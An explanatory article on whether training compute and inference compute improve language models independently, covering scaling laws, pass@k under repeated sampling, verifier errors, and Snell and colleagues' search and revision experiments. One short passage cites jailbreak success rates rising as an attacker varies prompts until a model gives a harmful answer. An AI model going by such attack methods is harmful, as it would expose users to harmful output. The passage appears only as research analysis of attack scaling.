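# Training compute and inference compute as separate routes to better model performance

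## What training compute and inference compute are, and what it means to call them orthogonal

A machine-learning model is first trained and then used for inference. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output, until the model fits a large body of data. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model computes answers to new inputs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the train-then-infer paradigm. Training compute is the arithmetic used to fit the parameters, both in pretraining, the first long run over general data, and in any later training. Inference compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the arithmetic used to produce an answer once the parameters are fixed.

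Increasing either training compute or inference compute can improve a model's results. Researchers often call the two orthogonal, meaning roughly that each improves results independently of the other. Whether they are orthogonal matters to anyone dividing a budget between them, but the term covers several different claims, and an experiment that supports one may not settle the others.

### What the two budgets cost

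Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the compute per token for the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. To process one token, a transformer uses each of its N parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, which comes to about 2N FLOPs. Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, or 6ND FLOPs for D tokens. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOPs for each token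 the model generates.

Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Generating a thousand-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so training used as much compute as about four billion such answers. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, and generating each token takes about 2N, so total inference compute equals training compute once a model of any size has generated 3D tokens.

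The 2N figure leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. That part grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts ran to only 1,024 tokens. In a transformer whose internal vectors have 4,096 entries, the omitted part equals 2N at around 49,000 tokens of context, so 2N underestimates the compute needed for very long answers.

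There are four main ways to use extra inference compute. Repeated sampling draws several independent answers to the same question and then selects one. Search builds an answer in steps, extending the promising partial answers and dropping the rest. In revision, the model rewrites an earlier attempt. In longer reasoning, the model writes out more intermediate work before answering. These methods typically leave no lasting change in the model, as Niu and colleagues point out, so their benefits differ from those of training. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a better-trained model helps with every future query, while extra inference compute helps only with the current query but can be reserved for hard or valuable ones.

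### Scaling laws, loss and accuracy

A training scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it. Zhao describes these formulas as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, useful only while the architecture, data and evaluation stay comparable. The performance measure is usually the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by only about 5%.

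The best-known training law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and then built Chinchilla to test their conclusions. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of data. Minimising L while holding 6ND constant gives the best split of a training budget. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in about equal proportion, and they trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter.

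Their published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, not 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085, β = 0.366) imply about 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that takes less compute to run deliberately overtrain a smaller one on far more data. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the formula fitted the original runs well as a whole but did worse when they fitted it to small runs and extrapolated to budgets up to 50 times larger.

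Users care more about accuracy on tasks than about loss, and the two can behave quite differently. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps from loss to accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The calculation starts with the log probability of the correct answer, rescales that probability against the other options, and then records only whether the correct option ranked highest. On one science benchmark, the log probability correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the final step to accuracy weakened the link further. This happens because the later measures also depend on the probability of the wrong options. A model can assign more probability to the right answer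 and still fail the question because the probability it assigns to one wrong answer grew faster.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks directly from training compute, with an average error of about two percentage points on larger held-out models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture fixed and left runs near chance level out of their fits. Fixed data also seem to matter when predicting capabilities from loss. According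 to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data do not change.

A more basic problem with using loss to study orthogonality is that drawing a hundred answers instead of one doesn't change it. Loss measures the probability that a model assigns to existing text, so the Chinchilla formula has no term for inference compute. Comparing training and inference budgets requires a measure that both can change, such as accuracy or pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct.

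### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Authors rarely define "orthogonal". Hoffmann and colleagues call retrieval, in which a model looks things up in a collection of documents, an "orthogonal approach" to improving language models, but in the next sentence they say its effect is like that of more training data. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) says inference compute improves models in a way that "complements" training compute. This is no clearer, because to an economist, complements are goods that make each other more valuable, so they are not independent.

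In the weakest sense, calling training and inference compute orthogonal means that either can change while the other stays fixed. This is true almost by construction. Anyone can sample one answer or a thousand from a finished model, and a developer can train on more data without changing the compute used per token at inference. Model size is the exception, since the parameter count N appears in both compute formulas. Doubling a model's size doubles the compute per token, so the same inference compute generates half as many tokens.

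The strict meaning is that the budgets are additive. Write f(T, I) for performance with training compute T and inference compute I. The claim is then

f(T, I) = g(T) + h(I)

for some functions g and h. It follows that raising I by a given amount brings the same gain whatever the value of T. A third usage has "orthogonal" mean that the budgets are not interchangeable: no increase in one can make up for a cut in the other.

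Whether the gains from training compute and inference compute add depends on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose that more training compute halves a model's error rate, and that more inference compute also halves it.

| | Accuracy, small inference budget | Accuracy, large inference budget | Gain in points | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small training budget | 60% | 80% | 20 | halved |
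| Large training budget | 80% | 90% | 10 | halved |

The effects of training and inference compute are not additive in percentage points, because extra inference compute improves the better-trained model by only half as many points as the less-trained one, but they are exactly additive on the logarithm of the error rate. Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim that the effects are additive is incomplete unless the scale is specified.

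The choice of scale can also make the two kinds of compute appear to interact. Zhao suggests that inference compute helps a model of middling skill most, since a weak model mostly repeats its failures and a strong one has little left to gain. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100%, and if it follows an S-shaped curve of g(T) + h(I), equal increases in the sum raise it a lot in the middle and very little at the ends. Zhao's pattern would then appear even though the effects of the two kinds of compute simply add inside the curve.

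In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models varying amounts of a correct solution as a hint and measured how accuracy changed with the amount of hint and the model's scale. An S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of hint amount and scale, with a floor for very weak models, fitted the results with an average error of about three percentage points. Hints are not inference compute, since they give the model information it did not produce, but here too the two quantities were interchangeable. Lines of equal accuracy were roughly parallel diagonals, so a given amount of hint could substitute for a given increase in scale.

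Two inputs can therefore have additive effects and still substitute for each other over part of their range. The Chinchilla law, for example, adds a term for parameters to a term for data. With the corrected constants, halving Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and multiplying its data by 2.6 leaves the predicted loss unchanged, but requires about 30% more training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, the parameter term alone exceeds the two original terms combined, so no amount of data can bring the predicted loss back to its original value.

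Training and inference compute can contribute additively to performance and still substitute for each other. If performance is f(T, I) = g(T) + h(I), where T is training compute and I is inference compute, then a cut in T lowers g, and any increase in I that raises h by the same amount restores performance. An experiment that finds that a small model with many attempts matches a large model with one shows how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. That result contradicts the claim that the budgets are not interchangeable, but it does not contradict additivity.

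### Why additivity needs a crossed experiment

Testing additivity takes an experiment that varies both budgets together. In a crossed experiment, researchers train models at several levels of T, run every one of them at several levels of I, and fill in the whole grid. They can then check whether the gain from I is the same in every row, that is, whether

[f(T₂, I₂) − f(T₂, I₁)] − [f(T₁, I₂) − f(T₁, I₁)] = 0

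for each pair of training levels and each pair of inference levels.

Without a full grid of training and inference budgets, an experiment can't measure how much the gain from one depends on the level of the other. Raising inference compute on one model fills a single row of the grid, and comparing models at one attempt each fills a single column. Performance can rise smoothly along both, whatever the other cells contain. Comparing a small model that has a large inference budget with a large model that has a small one, as Snell and colleagues did in a well-known 2024 study, fills only two cells on a diagonal. Even a full grid of two rows and two columns is weak evidence if the performance scale isn't fixed in advance, because some order-preserving rescaling will always make the four scores additive, provided that each budget helps at both levels of the other. A serious test needs a scale chosen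 beforehand and more than two levels of each budget.

A reversal, where extra inference compute helps one model and harms another, is an interaction that no change of scale can remove. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that reversals can occur: longer reasoning can worsen performance when the training data under-represent the skills a task needs. This result concerns the content of the training data, not the amount of training compute, so it does not show that a larger training budget causes or removes reversals.

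Krajewski and colleagues ran a crossed experiment on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, varying training compute T and the number of attempts k. With Q for the pass@k rate, they fitted

log(−log Q) = log A + α log T + β log k + δ log T log k

On this scale, the budgets are additive only if δ is zero. Krajewski and colleagues included the last term because their plots against k grew steeper as training compute rose, meaning that each doubling of the attempts helped better-trained models more. They fitted the law to runs with smaller training budgets and at most 32 attempts, and its pass-rate predictions for the remaining data were off by about three percentage points on average. These results are fair evidence against additivity, though only for one benchmark and one scale. In percentage points, the better-trained model can gain less, since a model that already solves most problems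 has little room to improve.

The experiment also measures inference by the number of attempts, k, rather than by FLOPs. Each attempt by a larger model uses more compute, so equal k does not mean equal inference compute, and the choice of measure can determine whether the law is additive. A law with a separate term G/k^γ is additive in the number of attempts. But a budget of I FLOPs per token of answer allows I/2N attempts by a model of size N. Substituting this for k turns the term into G(2N/I)^γ, which multiplies a power of model size by a power of inference compute, so the law is no longer additive in the two.

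## Repeated sampling: how more attempts raise the chance of a correct answer

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to use more inference compute. Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so separate attempts at a problem differ, and some may be right where others are wrong. This helps a user only if at least one attempt is correct and a person or program then picks it out. Extra attempts do much more to raise the chance of producing a correct answer than to help identify it.

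### One problem, many attempts

Suppose that each attempt solves a problem with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a weaker model with p = 0.02 and a better-trained one with p = 0.20, and give each 16 attempts.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | Gain in points | Rise in ln(−ln(1 − pass@k)) |
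|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 2.0% | 27.6% | 25.6 | 2.77 |
| Better-trained model | 20.0% | 97.2% | 77.2 | 2.77 |

In percentage points, the better-trained model gains three times as much. The last column is the same for both models because taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a sum:

ln(−ln(1 − pass@k)) = ln(−ln(1 − p)) + ln k

Training changes only the term with p, and the number of attempts changes only ln k, so the effects of the two budgets add exactly on this scale. Sixteen attempts add ln 16, or 2.77, to any model's score. The effects still add when inference is counted in FLOPs, because replacing k with I/2N turns ln k into ln I − ln 2N, and the model-size term, −ln 2N, can be grouped with the training term.

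The interaction that Krajewski and colleagues found on HumanEval is compatible with this result because they used a different scale, log(−log pass@k). On that scale, 16 attempts move the weaker model in the table by 1.1 and the better-trained one by 4.0. A model can therefore follow the pass@k formula exactly and still show an interaction on that scale.

If p = 0, then (1 − p)^k is 1 for every k, so more attempts don't help, and only a change to the model, the prompt or the method can. In practice, a p of zero is hard to distinguish from a very small one, since 10,000 straight failures show only that p is probably below 0.0003. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, re-examined published records of 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta. All 10,000 attempts failed on 87 of 140 competitive-programming problems,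 but on only 2 of 128 competition mathematics problems.

### Problems of mixed difficulty

The formula for a single problem, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, does not hold for a benchmark average when p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, varies between problems. A model with p = 0.38 on half the problems and p = 0.02 on the other half has a single-attempt accuracy of 20%, the same as if p were 0.20 on every problem. With 16 attempts it reaches 64%, whereas a uniform p of 0.20 would give 97%, and ln(−ln(1 − pass@k)) rises by about 1.5 instead of 2.77. The model soon solves almost all of the easier half, and after that only the harder half has room to improve.

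Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting a benchmark's average accuracy into the single-problem formula overestimates pass@k, because problems vary in difficulty. Their scaling law instead models the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution.

Whether the budgets stay additive over a whole benchmark depends on how training changes that spread. Suppose extra training multiplies −ln(1 − p) by the same factor c on every problem, which roughly multiplies p by c when p is small. Then k attempts after the extra training are worth ck attempts before it. The pass@k curve, plotted against log k, keeps its shape and moves left by ln c, and the budgets are additive if pass@k is rescaled to make that curve a straight line. If training helps much more on some problems than on others, the curve changes shape and additivity can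 fail.

### Large Language Monkeys

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured such curves for models of that period. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F) and competitive programming (CodeContests), and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix. They called the share of problems with at least one correct attempt "coverage", which is pass@k averaged over a benchmark. If c of the N attempts at a problem are correct, an unbiased estimate of pass@k is the fraction of all possible sets of k attempts from those N that include at least one correct attempt.

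| Model and task | Coverage, 1 attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43%. The Pythia result on MATH is probably partly due to luck, because graders check only the final answer and the model can guess many times in 10,000 attempts. But when Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems by a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. They also found that the one GSM8K problem Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved had a wrong answer in the answer key.

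On some tasks, more attempts with a small model can be a better use of inference compute than fewer attempts with a large one. At equal inference FLOPs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, but the larger model nearly always had higher coverage on CodeContests. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

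Brown and colleagues overlaid the coverage curves of models from one family on the same task, and the curves looked like copies of one S-shaped curve shifted sideways along the logarithmic axis. Raising coverage from one level to another took about the same multiple of attempts for each model. Additivity predicts this pattern, but the Krajewski result can fit it too, since better-trained models would sit further along a shared curve, where it may be steeper on Krajewski's scale. The match is only approximate, however, and an overlay of plots can hide modest differences in slope that would add up to a large interaction over several orders of magnitude in the number of attempts.

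### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues also found that the negative logarithm of coverage often falls roughly as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is odd, because a power law falls far more slowly than the failure rate on any single problem. That rate is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, and the paper confirms that it does so in Brown's data.

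Their explanation lies in the hardest problems. Let the density of problems near p = 0 be C·p^(b−1), so that b measures how thinly very hard problems are spread. A small b means there are many of them. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and the average failure rate after many attempts is approximately

∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. When failures are rare, the negative logarithm of coverage nearly equals the failure rate, so it follows the same power law. Roughly speaking, after k attempts the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below 1/k, and their share of the benchmark shrinks only as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in coverage implies a power-law density of problems near zero.

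Halving the failure rate then takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. That is twice as many when b = 1, but about ten times as many when b = 0.3, where each further halving requires another tenfold increase.

The theory also explains an exception in data on jailbreaking, where an attacker varies a prompt until a model gives a harmful answer. The success rate against most models followed a power law, but against Llama 3 8B it rose faster. Every prompt had worked on that model within the sampling budget, so its data lacked the tail of very hard cases that produces a power law.

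For additivity, the useful form of the law is

ln(failure rate) = ln(C·Γ(b)) − b ln k

If training changes C but not b, the effects of training compute and inference compute on the logarithm of the error rate add together. If training raises b, each doubling of attempts cuts the better-trained model's error rate by a larger proportion. Multiplying every small p by the same factor changes only C, which again produces the sideways shift that Brown and colleagues saw.

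Estimating b from a few attempts is difficult because it depends on the problems the model has hardly ever solved. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the usual method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, forecasts poorly. This method treats overlapping estimates as independent, and at small k other terms can hide the eventual power law. They got better forecasts by fitting a Beta distribution of difficulty to the success counts and giving harder problems more attempts.

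Singh and Singh showed that such forecasts still depend heavily on the assumed distribution. With 16 attempts per problem on MATH, the data for Llama-3-70B-Instruct were compatible with a failure rate after 1,000 attempts of between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to 3.1% to 3.2%, although that calculation removed the noise that comes from having few problems.

### Choosing one answer

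Coverage is useful only if the correct attempt can be found. A proof checker can find it, and a good suite of software tests usually can. Most tasks have neither, so developers rely on cruder methods.

In majority voting, the system samples several outputs and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method for written-out reasoning, where the chains of reasoning may differ and only their final answers are compared. In best-of-N, the system generates N complete outputs and returns the one that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is anything that scores candidates, such as a test suite or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how good an answer is. Process reward models are verifiers that score each step, so they can guide a search before any answer is complete.

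In Brown's experiments, neither method improved as much as coverage did with more attempts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from voting, best-of-N or a combination of the two was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why voting levels off. With enough attempts, the winner of the vote is the model's most probable answer, so accuracy settles at the share of problems on which that answer is correct. When a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, coverage reached 88%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Voting still reached 45% because wrong attempts often give different answers, so a correct answer can win with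 well under half the votes.

When a model's most probable answer is wrong, voting over more samples lowers accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote over 15 samples raises accuracy from 60% to 79% for a model that is right 60% of the time, but lowers it from 40% to 21% for one that is right 40% of the time. If training moves a model from 40% to 60%, extra inference compute spent on voting goes from harmful to helpful, so the effects of training and inference compute cannot be additive on any scale of accuracy.

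The gap between coverage and selection also appears outside mathematics. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the point on a screen that an instruction refers to. Sampling eight predictions instead of one raised coverage by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points. But choosing the most central of the eight changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points, because the correct location often appeared just once or twice.

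*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that use no separately trained verifier, so the same model writes and judges the answers. Majority voting generally matched or beat best-of-N and repeated revision, especially for models trained to reason at length. Even with 256 samples per question, ordinary models fell short of the reasoning models. For instance, Llama-3.3-70B did not catch up with a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of a reasoning model. This is evidence of a limit on how far extra sampling can substitute for training, but only with these selection methods, because the samples may have included a correct answer much more often than the methods chose one.

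### What verifier errors cost

With a perfect verifier and any p above zero, enough attempts will solve the problem. A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a fraction q of wrong ones, and the system keeps trying until something passes. The accepted answer is then correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

which doesn't depend on the number of attempts allowed. With q = 0.05, the model with p = 0.02 can reach 29% at most, while the one with p = 0.20 can reach 83%. More inference compute cannot close that gap. Better training can, and so can a stricter verifier.

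In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on two sets of programming problems. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, then checked correctness with a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of these models, accuracy among the programs that passed the original tests was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so even unlimited retries could not have matched GPT-4o.

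They then assigned a penalty to wrong programs that pass the tests. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even if computation was free. Programs for easy problems pass early, so later attempts go increasingly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. This effect varied in size, and for the Code Llama models the error rate rose slowly enough to justify many more attempts when the penalty was low. These results come from short programs checked with human-written tests, and a more thorough test suite would raise the limit on what repeated sampling can achieve.

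Best-of-N has a related weakness, since it keeps the top score and therefore favours extremes. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat it as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Let both kinds of score follow bell curves, with correct answers scoring higher on average (μc > μw) and wrong answers more spread out (σw > σc). A few samples improve accuracy, because the averages dominate. With many samples, some wrong answer is likely to get an exceptionally high score, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The turn comes at roughly

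n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.3, n* is about 260. Even when accuracy does approach 100% as N grows, the error rate falls only as a power of N under these assumptions, much more slowly than with a perfect verifier.

### Spending inference compute on verification

If choosing the correct answer is the main difficulty, using more compute to check answers than to generate them may help. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, which both wrote and checked the solutions. The model wrote 200 solutions per question, then ran up to 50 separate checks on each. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs and searched it for errors. If the best solutions scored within 5% of each other but gave different answers, the model compared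 each pair 100 times.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. The last column is coverage, the most that any selection method could reach.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote | Checked by the model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
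| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

On one AIME question, checking the solutions identified a correct answer that majority voting would have missed. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. That solution scored 0.98 in the checks, against 0.36 for the most common answer. The pairwise comparisons also mattered, because without them the system answered 457 MATH questions correctly, fewer than majority voting did.

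Checking became more accurate as the number of candidate solutions grew, even on questions that already had at least one correct candidate. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. They therefore suggest that developers who plan to search over many solutions should care about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and that later training for single-attempt accuracy may reduce it.

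These results come from single runs, and AIME contributes only 15 questions. The full procedure was also expensive, at about $650 per AIME question. Discarding weak candidates early would cut that to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks would cut it to $12.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with Flash, which allows a small comparison of both models with and without it. With one attempt, Flash and Pro scored about the same on LiveBench Reasoning (65 and 63), but with checking Flash answered 19 more questions correctly and Pro 34 more. On LiveBench Math the gains were 8 and 31. Pro gained more on all four benchmarks, and its error rate also fell by a larger proportion on each, so the effects of model and procedure are not additive in either percentage points or the logarithm of the error rate. Pro's gains shrank when Flash checked its solutions,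 so part of the difference comes from Pro being the better checker. These results are only suggestive evidence about training and inference budgets, because Google has not given the two models' training compute and 200 attempts by Pro cost far more than 200 by Flash.

Another approach is to combine many mediocre verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines the scores of 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability largely from how often the verifiers agree, and weights their scores accordingly. It uses correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks and beat majority voting by 13.5%. Running dozens of verifiers on every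 candidate takes a lot of inference compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter model to reproduce the combined scores. This model required an additional training run, but it kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for verification by up to 99.97%.

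## Search and revision in the study by Snell and colleagues

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested search and revision, two alternatives to repeated sampling as ways to use more inference compute, and measured which kinds of question each one suits. A revised version with more experiments appeared under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The study is best known for comparing a smaller model using extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger, but the result depends on how well search and revision work.

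### The model, the benchmark and the difficulty bins

Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on the MATH benchmark, with 12,000 questions for training and 500 for testing. They chose mathematics because they expected inference compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge needed to answer a question and the hard part is drawing inferences from it.

To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to each test question and recorded the share that were correct. They ranked the questions by this success rate and split them into five bins of about 100, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest). Difficulty measured this way depends on both the question and the model, since a stronger model would rank the questions differently. The bins were better than MATH's human-assigned difficulty levels at predicting how much extra inference compute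 would help.

Sorting questions by success rate requires the correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. Snell and colleagues call this measure oracle difficulty. They also used predicted difficulty, which replaces the success rate with a trained verifier's average score over the same 2,048 answers. The two measures gave similar trends.

### Training a verifier to score steps

Snell and colleagues needed a process reward model to guide their searches. They first trained one on PRM800K, a public set of human judgements about individual solution steps, but even best-of-N sampling found wrong answers that the model scored highly. They suspected this was because the solutions in the dataset came from GPT-4, whose outputs differ from PaLM 2's.

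They therefore generated labels without human judges. For each training question, PaLM 2-S* wrote 16 solutions. From the end of every step in each solution, the model then completed the solution 16 more times. These completions are called rollouts, and the share that reached the correct answer became the step's label. If 12 of 16 rollouts succeeded, the label was 0.75. They trained the verifier to predict these labels by minimising

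−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where y is the label and ŷ is the prediction. The verifier's score therefore estimates how likely PaLM 2-S* is to finish correctly from a given point, which is slightly different from whether the step is valid.

Snell and colleagues scored each solution by the process reward model's score for its last step, which worked better than using the lowest step score or the product of all the step scores. Used this way, the model works like an outcome reward model, a verifier that gives one score to a complete solution. It still selected answers better than an outcome reward model they trained for comparison, and the gap grew with the number of samples. Learning to score steps seems to have made it better at scoring complete solutions too.

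### Three ways to use the verifier

The simplest method was best-of-N weighted. The model writes N complete solutions, the system adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. Three solutions that give the answer 5 and score 0.4 each would beat one solution that gives 7 and scores 0.9.

With a budget of N = 16 and a beam width of M = 4, beam search works as follows:

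1. The model writes 16 candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best N/M, or four.
3. The model writes four possible next steps for each one kept, which brings the number of candidates back to 16.
4. The system repeats the scoring and expansion until the solutions are complete, for up to 40 rounds.

The system then chooses among the 16 final solutions by weighted best-of-N.

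Lookahead search changes how beam search scores a step. The model first writes up to k further steps, always choosing the most probable token, and the verifier then scores the point it reaches. The score should be more accurate because the solution is closer to its end, but the extra steps take compute. Snell and colleagues counted this compute as N × (k + 1) samples, so a search with N = 16 and k = 3 counts the same as 64 complete solutions.

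Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards the maximum of 256 samples, and beam search often ended up doing worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

The likely reason is that a more thorough search also finds more solutions that the verifier scores too highly. Some high-scoring solutions from search ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Best-of-N shares this weakness, but it chooses only among solutions that the model wrote without guidance. Beam search uses the verifier's scores to select at every step, so errors in the scores can accumulate.

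The results depended on question difficulty. On levels 1 and 2, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On levels 3 and 4, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. Snell and colleagues explain that the verifier is already mostly right on easier questions, so more search mainly amplifies its errors. On harder questions, the model rarely produces a correct solution unaided, and guidance on each step helps it find one. No method made much progress on level 5.

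Because difficulty depends on the model, more training can turn a level 3 question into a level 1 question. Extra beam search might then hurt on that question instead of helping, which would mean that the effects of training and inference compute are not additive. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it compares different questions for one model rather than the same questions for models with different amounts of training. A system could also avoid the loss by switching to best-of-N.

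### Training a model to revise its answers

Earlier studies had found that simply asking language models to correct their reasoning did little good, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S*, training it further on examples of revision.

Snell and colleagues sampled 64 separate answers to each training question and assembled them into artificial sequences of zero to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. The last wrong answer was the one whose text was closest to the correct answer, measured by the number of characters that would have to change. They picked the other wrong answers at random. They paired the last wrong answer with a similar correct one to teach the model to find and fix a mistake rather than start again. They trained the model only to produce the correct answer at the end.

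The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose gradually over successive revisions, even when a chain went beyond the four earlier attempts it had seen in training. In these longer chains, the model saw only the four most recent attempts. But it also turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones. Every earlier attempt in the training sequences was wrong, so the model had no examples of leaving a correct answer alone. The final attempt in a chain is not always the best, so the system has to choose among all the attempts by majority vote or with a verifier.

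Snell and colleagues also had to train a new verifier. The process reward model was trained on the original model's solutions and was less accurate on revised ones, so they trained an outcome reward model whose input also included the earlier attempts. Including those attempts slightly improved its selections.

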